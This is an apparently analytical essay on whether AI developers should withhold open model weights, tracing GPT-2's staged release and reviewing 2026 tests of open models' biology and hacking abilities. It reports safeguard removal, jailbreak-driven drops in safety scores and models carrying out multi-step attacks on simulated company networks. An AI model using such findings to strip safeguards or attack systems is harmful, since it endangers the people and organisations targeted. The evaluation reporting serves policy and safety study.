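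The same test could also produce unequal results. Suppose an open model and a closed model can both find and exploit flaws in banks' software. The closed model might pass and the open one fail, because only the closed model's developer can control how people use it. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, charges in his headline that the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good. The charge has some merit, because customers value the freedom to alter a model and use it unsupervised, and that freedom would make the model fail. But it also makes the open model more dangerous, and a test that ignored this would not measure what happens after release.

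Anthropic gave a fuller answer in a draft bill shared privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, near-term and serious enough to cost over $1 billion or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. A model that fails badly enough could therefore stay off the market, but a judge would still have to decide whether a small chance of a huge disaster, like the pandemic behind Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, counts as foreseeable and near-term.

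Anthropic's earlier framework, on which the bill builds, covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These limits spare small companies, but revenue and spending only roughly indicate how dangerous a developer's models are. A developer that spent less by learning from others' models could build one as capable as those covered and still fall outside the rules.

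Other proposals would give officials more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under discussion in Congress in early December. They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require a developer to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

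### Enforcing a failed test

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the government to ban models that fail testing, and objects that its voluntary testing programme apparently leaves out open models. He rejects the argument that testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards, since people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. Marks answers that argument better by proposing that evaluators remove the safeguards before assessing the model.

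Opponents also say that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that all of these are subject to US law. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and unattractive to ordinary businesses. It would do much less to stop a determined group that already had a copy, so the government would need to act before publication, which it can't do when the developer is in China.

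Both MacCarthy and Amodei therefore want China's cooperation. Amodei thinks China may agree to limited measures against biological weapons made with AI, since these threaten it too. MacCarthy would let a model into the US market only if its developer followed US safety rules. This would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to accept testing, which they lack while open models are exempt.

If China refused, American companies might lose their lead while they waited for test results. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a delay need not shrink the lead, because Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training on their outputs. Suppose this is worth six months of progress. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would be learning from material about six months older, so the gap might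 hardly change. This argument is about delays to closed American models, and does not show that a Chinese company would delay a dangerous open one.

### Tiers of access and scheduled releases

Testing allows for options between publication and secrecy. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes tiers of access, with stricter conditions for more dangerous models. Existing models that a credible standard rated as low-risk would stay freely available. If a leading model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without being able to take the weights away. A model too dangerous for any tier would stay private.

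Tiered access would preserve some of the safety research that refusing to release any weights would prevent. Its weakness is that weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did onto the internet. A sandbox is safer, but researchers can run only the experiments its owner allows.

The Manhattan Institute wants to combine testing with a requirement to release more open models. American AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute would require any company that claimed this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent evaluation. It complains that American releases are voluntary and irregular, which pushes developers towards Chinese models. Chinese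 models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones.

The published models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and unlikely to reveal the companies' secrets. The institute admits that few models would meet all three conditions. Supporters of the precedent argument want companies to get used to withholding weights, but under the institute's proposal companies would expect to publish them unless a model failed a test. Customers waiting for a scheduled release would press the evaluators to pass the model, so the plan depends on evaluators who can resist that pressure.

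### Whether testing replaces the precedent argument

Testing harmless models would bring much of the benefit that supporters of a precedent expect from withholding them. It gives evaluators practice, and it can establish in law that a government may stop a release. It also fits the norm Connor Leahy hoped for when he kept his copy of GPT-2 private, under which a researcher could delay a release for further evaluation without ridicule. Özcan and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's decision to delay its open model for tests might "set an important precedent". But the early evidence was discouraging. Within weeks of the release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

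Testing also answers the claim that developers must withhold harmless models because nobody knows which model will be the first dangerous one. If evaluators examine every leading model and their tests work, they will find the dangerous one when it appears. The claim holds only to the extent that tests miss dangers, and a safety margin compensates for some of those misses.

But a company whose models always pass never has to withhold one. After ten passes, its managers may treat the test as a formality, and its customers will have built their products around the next release. When the eleventh model fails, the company will have no experience of refusing to publish. Withholding harmless models would have given it that experience and limited the number of customers who depended on its releases.

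How much this matters depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous release would kill a million people, and that withholding harmless models lowers its probability by 0.3 percentage points but does as much harm as 1,500 deaths. Withholding then prevents 3,000 expected deaths, for a net gain of 1,500. If testing lowers the probability by only 0.2 points, it prevents 2,000 expected deaths, but if it does only as much harm as 100 deaths, the net gain is 1,900 and testing is the better policy. If the release would instead kill eight billion people, withholding would prevent 24 million expected deaths and testing 16 million, so withholding would be better despite the greater harm it does.

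Someone who fears a disaster on the scale of a pandemic can therefore accept testing as a less restrictive way to get most of what a precedent offers. Sparing harmless models isn't enough reason for someone who fears extinction to prefer testing, unless those models also help researchers prevent a takeover, as Greenblatt believes. If they don't, that person has to judge whether a habit of testing models or a habit of withholding them would make a company more likely to keep a dangerous one private.

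## Does withholding a harmless model create a lasting norm?

GPT-2 is the best available test of the precedent argument. OpenAI withheld it in February 2019 partly to influence how other developers publish their work. As far as is known, the model did little harm, and developers' decisions over the more than seven years since show whether they followed OpenAI's example.

Developers also withhold weights so they can sell access, or because tests show that a model is dangerous. The best evidence for the precedent argument would be a case in which a developer stood to gain from releasing a model's weights, had no strong reason to think the model dangerous, and withheld the weights because others had done the same.

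### OpenAI's two reasons

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the largest version could continue for several paragraphs, though users usually needed a few tries to get a good result. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or produce spam. It published a much smaller version and withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

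That was a direct-risk argument, but OpenAI held it tentatively. It was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and called the decision an experiment. It also hoped GPT-2 would give AI researchers a case to study, because it believed they would eventually need norms about what to publish, a question biologists and computer-security specialists had long debated. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, stated this second reason more plainly in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that researchers who one day built a machine with general intelligence would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because AI had none.

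GPT-2 is an imperfect test because OpenAI did not know in February that the model was harmless. It became a better test during the year, as OpenAI continued to delay the full release even though no evidence of harm appeared.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when it published a second version and started sharing the two largest versions with outside researchers.

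| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release so far and a model-sharing contract |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

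OpenAI's early announcements listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but they are the same models. Synced (2019) reported the final release on 5 November, a little under nine months after the first.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how people were already using the smallest version, how much demand there was for a better one, and how soon others would build an equivalent. It concluded that many groups could already train a model similar to the 355-million-parameter version.

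Four universities and institutes studied the larger models. In a Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen which of the model's articles to show, as a propagandist would, so the figure does not describe its average output. OpenAI said in August that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the 774-million-parameter version because it had seen several useful applications and no attempt at malicious use.

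By November, researchers at Cornell had scored three of the versions for credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version, which OpenAI published in May, scored 6.07. The 774-million version, published in August, scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. But the increase was only 0.19 points because OpenAI had already published the August version and was comparing the full model with that. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version, a difference more than four times as large. Bengio and colleagues' warning about a rising baseline therefore applies to staged releases too.

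The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that extremists could use it to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought a working filter would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence that anyone had done so. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and nobody could monitor what people did with their own copies.

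### How long the delay lasted

The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard estimated the cost of training a copy of the model (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*). He assumed that it needed ten times the computing of its predecessor. Renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 after some trial and error. Buying eight and training the model over ten months would cost around $20,000. He expected another organisation to train a copy after "at least a couple of months".

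By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". This is the best evidence from that year that OpenAI's example restrained others. But OpenAI also said the conversations were awkward because they involved proprietary systems, and some of these groups may never have intended to publish.

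The restraint ended within days. Two master's students at Brown University, who had no experience with language models, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on about $50,000 worth of computing and put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that OpenAI's strategy rested on the assumption that such models were hard to copy, which they had just disproved. They also argued that a large language model was the best tool for recognising text written by another one, so publication would help defenders. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success. Connor Leahy, by contrast, had spent an hour talking with OpenAI's staff, and he withheld his weaker copy. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that the norm spread through personal contact and had less influence on people who lacked it.

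OpenAI withheld the full model for about ten more weeks, when doing so could no longer have prevented much harm. By November other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI said it had continued with its plan "to provide the community with a test case of a full staged release process". This delay is the clearest example of a major developer acting on the precedent argument, although it was short and OpenAI gave up almost nothing.

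### Publicity, disclosure and practice

Howard reported that many academics complained that GPT-2 was nothing special, and that OpenAI had withheld it to create hype by implying it was too powerful to share. IEEE Spectrum quotes the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who thought the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how "unremarkable" the technology was. GPT-2 used much the same design as OpenAI's previous model, with more data and computing power.

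GPT-2 could have been dangerous even though it was technically unoriginal. A familiar method can produce a newly harmful result when someone spends more on it, and Howard pointed out that people outside the field were amazed by GPT-2. The accusation of hype had more to do with how OpenAI announced the model. The company had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing access to most researchers, and newspapers then ran headlines about a robot apocalypse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of general dangers but no rigorous assessment that others could check.

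EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", the name of the security practice that Marks later adapted. The phrase implies eventual publication, and OpenAI had given no date for publishing GPT-2. EFF also thought people needed to study the model to prepare for it, because no company could fix the public's willingness to believe convincing fakes. The staged release partly addressed these objections, since researchers got larger versions every few months and some could study the full model. But OpenAI still set no firm date. In August it planned to publish the last version "in a few months" and said that misuse or a partner's findings might change that plan.

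EFF also feared the precedent. Private laboratories already had commercial reasons to keep data and code secret, and they published mainly because publishing was the norm in research. If a respected organisation broke that norm, large companies might decide that secrecy was acceptable. EFF agreed with supporters of the precedent argument that one decision could influence many later ones, but thought the influence would be harmful. It asked OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult outside experts before making such decisions.

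*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a March 2019 essay in The Gradient by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman, defends OpenAI for withholding the full GPT-2 model. Zelikman worried that campaigners and governments could use GPT-2 to fake public support by posting large numbers of short comments that all looked different. He accepted that a copy would probably appear within months, and that the corporations and governments with the most to gain could build their own. He still wanted OpenAI to withhold GPT-2, which he called "a good toy example", because researchers could develop expectations and guidelines on "lower-consequence examples" before they faced harder ones.

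Zelikman did not expect a professional norm to be enough, because he thought some organisation would eventually do anything that was profitable and legal. He wanted laws and international agreements to follow, and he thought withholding GPT-2 was useful because it started an argument that might lead to legislation. The decision did start that argument. In June 2019, OpenAI discussed synthetic text in testimony to Congress, and it worked with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and charities, on publication norms. No law restricting model weights resulted at the time, and five years later the NTIA considered the question and advised against restrictions for the moment.

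Howard would not say which side was right. He disliked the idea of releasing a powerful tool without warning, which security specialists compare to an attack on a flaw nobody has had time to repair. But he thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000. Withholding the model would hardly slow such a government, and everyone else would understand less about what that government was using.

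### Who copied OpenAI

OpenAI's example had a visible effect in 2019. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, calls the company a "norm entrepreneur", someone who tries to change what a community considers acceptable. She mentions AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, as well as the University of Washington, the Allen Institute and Hugging Face.

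AI21 copied OpenAI's practice of releasing a smaller version, but its stated reason was that this version was equivalent in size to models already public, so releasing it would add little risk. The same reasoning would have let AI21 publish a larger version as soon as somebody else published a model of that size. If the limit rises with the largest published model, the norm can delay a release but can't prevent a series of increasingly large ones.

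The team behind GROVER, a model that could write fake news and detect it, departed further from OpenAI's approach. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, the doctoral student Rowan Zellers writes that GPT-2's staged release partly inspired the team's decision. The researchers published the smaller models and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. But Zellers thought that withholding research prototypes might make the danger worse, because the largest GROVER model had cost only $35,000 to train, a serious propagandist could afford a better one, and defenders needed a model to practise on. He also disliked having made up the access rules alone, because the next laboratory might choose different ones.

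Even some people who doubted that GPT-2 needed withholding thought that doing so could set a useful example. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent by showing developers an alternative to publishing everything at once. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute, praised OpenAI's intention but questioned the publicity around the decision.

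Papers continued to recommend the idea for some years. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which Stanford researchers published in 2021, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model, because auditors might otherwise soften their criticism for fear of losing access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as a tactic that is still recommended, but shows how it can fail. Stability AI at first offered Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

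The laboratories that had followed OpenAI's example later published the weights of large models. Hugging Face led the project that published BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in 2022, under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses. The Allen Institute later published its OLMo models, AI21 published its Jamba models, and Leahy's group EleutherAI released a 20-billion-parameter model, more than 13 times the size of GPT-2. These releases were not necessarily reckless, since researchers knew more about such models by then and several developers had given reasons for publishing. But if withholding GPT-2 had created a lasting reluctance to publish weights, it should have been strongest in these groups.

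### GPT-3 and the paid service

OpenAI faced the same decision again in June 2020, 16 months after it announced GPT-2. It offered GPT-3, a far more capable model, to approved customers through a service and did not publish the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few organisations could run them, so a service would reach more small businesses. A service also let OpenAI cut off people who misused the model.

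Commercial reasons alone would explain why OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, and OpenAI put them first. Direct risk also contributed. The company recalled its worry about malicious use of GPT-2, which it said was hard to prevent after publication, and it reviewed each proposed application of GPT-3 before approving it. It did not say it was keeping the weights private to maintain a norm. If OpenAI had followed its 2019 precedent, it would have published GPT-3's weights in steps, starting with the smallest version, but it never published any of them.

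Crootof had warned eight months earlier that an organisation might exaggerate safety concerns to justify secrecy that served its own interests. She proposed that developers explain what a model could do and why they were withholding it, so that others could challenge weak excuses. OpenAI was open about its financial motive, but the critics of 2019 could now point out that it was profiting from a practice it had earlier called responsible.

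EFF had predicted that large labs would come to accept secrecy, and by 2023 several of the leading ones kept their best models closed. OpenAI's initial decision to withhold GPT-2 may have made that easier by giving them a respectable reason. But these companies also had products to sell and already had the most to gain from secrecy, and we can't know what they would have done if OpenAI had published GPT-2 on the first day.

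OpenAI (2024) described its history of these decisions to the NTIA. It said that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish GPT-2. It kept its flagship models behind a service for the reasons it had given in 2020. As an example, it said that it and Microsoft had recently found and disrupted government-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. In the same years it had published the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. A company following a general norm against publishing weights would not have released them. OpenAI was deciding about each model separately, roughly as the second engineer in the earlier example expected.

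### Meta and OpenAI change places

A norm against releasing weights would have to restrain developers like Meta. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving a model away and could gain a great deal. According to OpenAI, the usual attractions of publishing weights are reputation, recruitment and outside developers who build on the technology and improve it.

In February 2023, Meta limited the first LLaMA weights to approved researchers, much as the GROVER team had done. The caution of 2019 may have influenced this decision somewhat, though restricting a research model to researchers also protects a company from complaints. The weights leaked, but rather than guard its next model better, Meta published Llama 2 that July for almost anyone to use, including commercially. Commercial interest explains that decision well, and a norm of withholding did not prevent it. Meta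 also had little reason to withhold Llama 2 because of direct risk, since even people who feared later models, such as Marks and Ngo, thought it had done more good than harm.

OpenAI then came under pressure to publish. On 31 January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's open-weight R1 had attracted worldwide attention, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in answer to a question on Reddit that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the matter was not their highest priority. In August OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights.

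Altman was talking about OpenAI's general approach, not GPT-2 in particular. Even so, he had said publicly that OpenAI, which had tried to make withholding respectable, had withheld too much. Competition from open Chinese models probably had more to do with this than any change in the evidence about danger. OpenAI also gave up little by publishing gpt-oss, because it kept the stronger GPT-5 closed.

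OpenAI did keep one practice from 2019, testing how a model could be misused before releasing it. It trained gpt-oss on malicious tasks before release, much as Middlebury had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts. OpenAI had also told the NTIA in 2024 that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways hostile users might modify it. The experiment with withholding GPT-2 is therefore better evidence that a developer can learn to test its models before release than that it can learn to withhold them.

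Meta moved in the opposite direction. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI became more powerful. In 2026 it kept its Muse Spark model closed, then released Muse Glimmer with open weights later that year.

Zuckerberg's statement suggests that Meta withheld the model because of direct risk, but Meta was also spending heavily on AI and had reason to sell its best model. Public statements can't show how much each reason counted. Either way, the decision counts against the view of the first engineer in the earlier example, who thought that a company known for publishing its models would later publish a dangerous one. Meta had done more than any other American company to make open weights popular, yet it closed its flagship when its interests or its view of the danger changed. It then published another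 model within months, so neither publishing nor withholding seems to have committed it to much.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because, the company said, the model could already find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations that build or protect such software, so that they could start repairing the flaws before models with similar abilities became common.

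Anthropic based this decision on direct risk, and it would have made sense even if nobody had ever withheld GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI described misuses it could imagine and admitted that it might be wrong, whereas Anthropic could point to particular flaws the model had found. Anthropic also had software companies to notify, so its restriction was much closer to responsible disclosure than the withholding of GPT-2 was. The restriction probably cost Anthropic money, since it had a commercial reason to sell the model widely, although a company can also gain publicity by calling its product too dangerous for general sale.

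Anthropic withholds the weights of all its Claude models, and with Mythos Preview it also limited who could use the service. That decision shows that a developer will accept some loss when it has evidence of danger, but it does not show that a company that normally publishes its weights would do the same.

However, three of the seven people who signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. The arrangement for Mythos Preview, in which selected partners study a model that the public can't use, resembles the one they helped design at OpenAI. That experience may have made it easier for Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview quickly. This reading of the evidence is the most favourable to the precedent argument, but it can't be tested, because people who worried enough about misuse to withhold GPT-2 might have restricted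 Mythos Preview without that experience.

### Rivals abroad

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. By then, OpenAI had kept its strongest language models closed for six years, and Anthropic had never released the weights of a Claude model. That was enough time for their example to bind Chinese developers if it could, yet Moonshot did not follow it. Releasing weights can allow outsiders to improve a Chinese company's model and attract foreign users who might not trust the company's own service.

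American restraint may increase that reward. If the best American models are available only through paid services, a foreign company that publishes the weights of a slightly weaker model would attract users who want to run a model privately. A norm that only American companies followed could therefore make the next Chinese release more likely.

When several developers can build a dangerous model, a norm has to reach nearly all of them before it does much good. Suppose that five companies could each build one and that each has an independent 50 per cent chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is about 97 per cent. If a norm stops one company from ever publishing, that chance falls only to about 94 per cent. If it cuts every company's chance of publishing to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one publishes falls to 41 per cent.

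The Chinese government could regulate every Chinese developer. In July 2026 it seemed to be encouraging them to publish their weights, and Fortune noted that Xi Jinping argued for openness in the same month as the American companies' letter. A Beijing developer that withheld its weights out of respect for an American norm would have been acting against both its commercial interest and Xi's stated position. That position could change, however. Some reports in 2026 suggested that China might limit open releases, and the government would have good reason to if it came to see the best models as strategic assets or as a danger to itself. Such a limit could greatly reduce the risk from Chinese models, but China would impose it for its own interests, and a California developer's choice to withhold a harmless model would have little influence on that decision.

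Testing may spread to other countries more easily than withholding. Z.AI's gradual release of GLM-5.3 looks much like OpenAI's release of GPT-2, though Z.AI may not have had GPT-2 in mind. The early stages only delayed publication, so Z.AI could adopt the practice without giving up the business it had built on open weights. The release is weak evidence that Z.AI would withhold a model that failed its tests, because it did not face that choice with GLM-5.3.

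### The comparison with Asilomar

Biologists have a better-known example of caution before proven harm. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures matched to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the work proved safer than Berg's group had feared.

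Asilomar supports part of the precedent argument. Scientists accepted limits on work that turned out to be mostly harmless, and the committees that grew out of those limits still review experiments. They did not lose credibility for the early caution when the feared epidemic failed to appear, perhaps because they loosened the rules as evidence came in.

The comparison with Asilomar fails in several ways. The biologists restricted how people did experiments but left them free to publish the results. A laboratory can contain a bacterium while scientists work on it, but a developer can't contain weights after publishing them. The general pause also lasted only about seven months before graded safety rules replaced it, which makes Asilomar closer to Marks's proposal for testing than to a lasting norm of withholding.

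The biologists also had a way to enforce the rules, because most of the American researchers depended on public grants and the NIH could refuse money to a laboratory that ignored its guidelines. OpenAI had no such power over the students at Brown in 2019, and no funder has it over Meta or Moonshot now. The nearest equivalent would be denying the two companies access to a market they both need, which a government can do but another developer can't.

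## How dangerous are the open-weight models of 2026?

The claim that present models pose no existential-scale risk now applies to Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, all released in 2026. A model could endanger very many people by helping someone start a pandemic, attacking computers that societies depend on, or escaping human control. There is better evidence on some of these dangers than on others.

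Refusals are a poor measure of how dangerous any of the open-weight models is. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber-attack or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term for copies that no longer refuse. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test the August version of V4 Pro but had no control over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that determined attempts to bypass the safeguards cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Added guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but a downloader can leave them out, so the most important tests measure what a model can do without them.

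### Biology

The best-known early test is a 2023 hackathon with Llama 2, which Sam Marks did not count as evidence of a new harm. Gopal and colleagues, several of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave participants an hour with the 70-billion-parameter version. Jeff Kaufman, who also worked at SecureBio, thought the study showed convincingly that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Like Marks, he objected that it had no comparison group with only a web search. He guessed that such a group would have done quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at 17 per cent.

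In 2025, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, it added little to what other open models could already do. The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was safe, which Ryan Greenblatt doubted.

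Neither test measured whether a model's help gets people further in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of that question in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Some had help from AI models from mid-2025 and the others had only the internet, the comparison Kaufman had wanted. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

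With groups of nearly equal size, those percentages correspond to four people and five. A difference of one person is almost no evidence of which group had the advantage. The results are also compatible with AI having nearly doubled the success rate, and a trial of this size would probably have missed a true doubling. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, because far more than four people would have finished if the models had turned most novices into competent virologists.

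The result also suggests that a lack of practical skill was holding people back. Someone who has read the right instructions can still contaminate a cell culture, and a model can't see the mistake through a chat window. A new model's higher score on a written test doesn't remove that obstacle, so the result is a reason to doubt forecasts based only on test scores.

The trial's null result is much weaker evidence about other people and later models. Anthropic's concern about Claude Opus 4 was about people with basic technical training, not novices. A pandemic needs only one success, and the person most likely to succeed may be a trained biologist, whom the trial did not study. Open models were trailing closed ones by several months, so the best open models probably matched those in the trial between late 2025 and spring 2026. The null result therefore applies roughly to the open models that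 came before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. No comparable trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published.

Written tests suggest that the later models are much more knowledgeable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in December 2025 that the best models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and diagnosing failed experiments. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, which would bring open models to that level between April and August 2026. Consistent with this estimate, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's August model exceeded human baselines on some biology tests and might lower the knowledge needed to troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind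 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks.

The open models of late 2026 can probably advise on laboratory work about as well as the leading closed models of late 2025. It is still unknown how much that advice helps people carry out the work.

### Cyber attack

Hacking tests are easier to interpret, because a model can carry out an attack inside a simulated network and testers can see how far it gets. In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

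The institute also ran longer simulations, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From its combined results, AISI estimates the open models' overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It gives less weight to the simulations because it has only a few of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

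Kimi K3 arrived too late for that comparison. In a separate assessment, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model while it was available only through a hosted service. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test built on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a flaw to using it to run arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious outcome.

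| Model | Score on browser flaws | Flaws taken to the most serious outcome | Average steps completed in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| Leading US closed models | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

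Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on these. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of serious attacks. If this is right, closed developers' safeguards slow the spread of dangerous skills even to open models. But the accusation is unproven, and the next model shows that a developer can give a model those skills in other ways.

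### A forecast from April 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, became the first to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, the first open-weight model should finish it between August and November 2026.

It happened slightly sooner. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3 had finished the simulation in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had said it would publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it published them after the test. By this measure, the open model was three to four months behind.

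One success in ten attempts is weak evidence for a date, though. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 5 per cent, it would have had about a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten, and the forecast would then have looked too early rather than too late. Average progress is a steadier measure. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. That puts Kimi K3 about five months behind, near the middle of AISI's range.

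The forecast therefore came true in the sense that an open model completed the task at least once. It is less clear whether any open model could complete it reliably by November, because AISI does not appear to have published results on the same simulation for GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The best closed models were completing it in six or seven of ten attempts by July.

An attacker may not need a reliable model. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But against a real company, each failure might alert somebody. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its designers built in. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

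### Open models after Kimi K3

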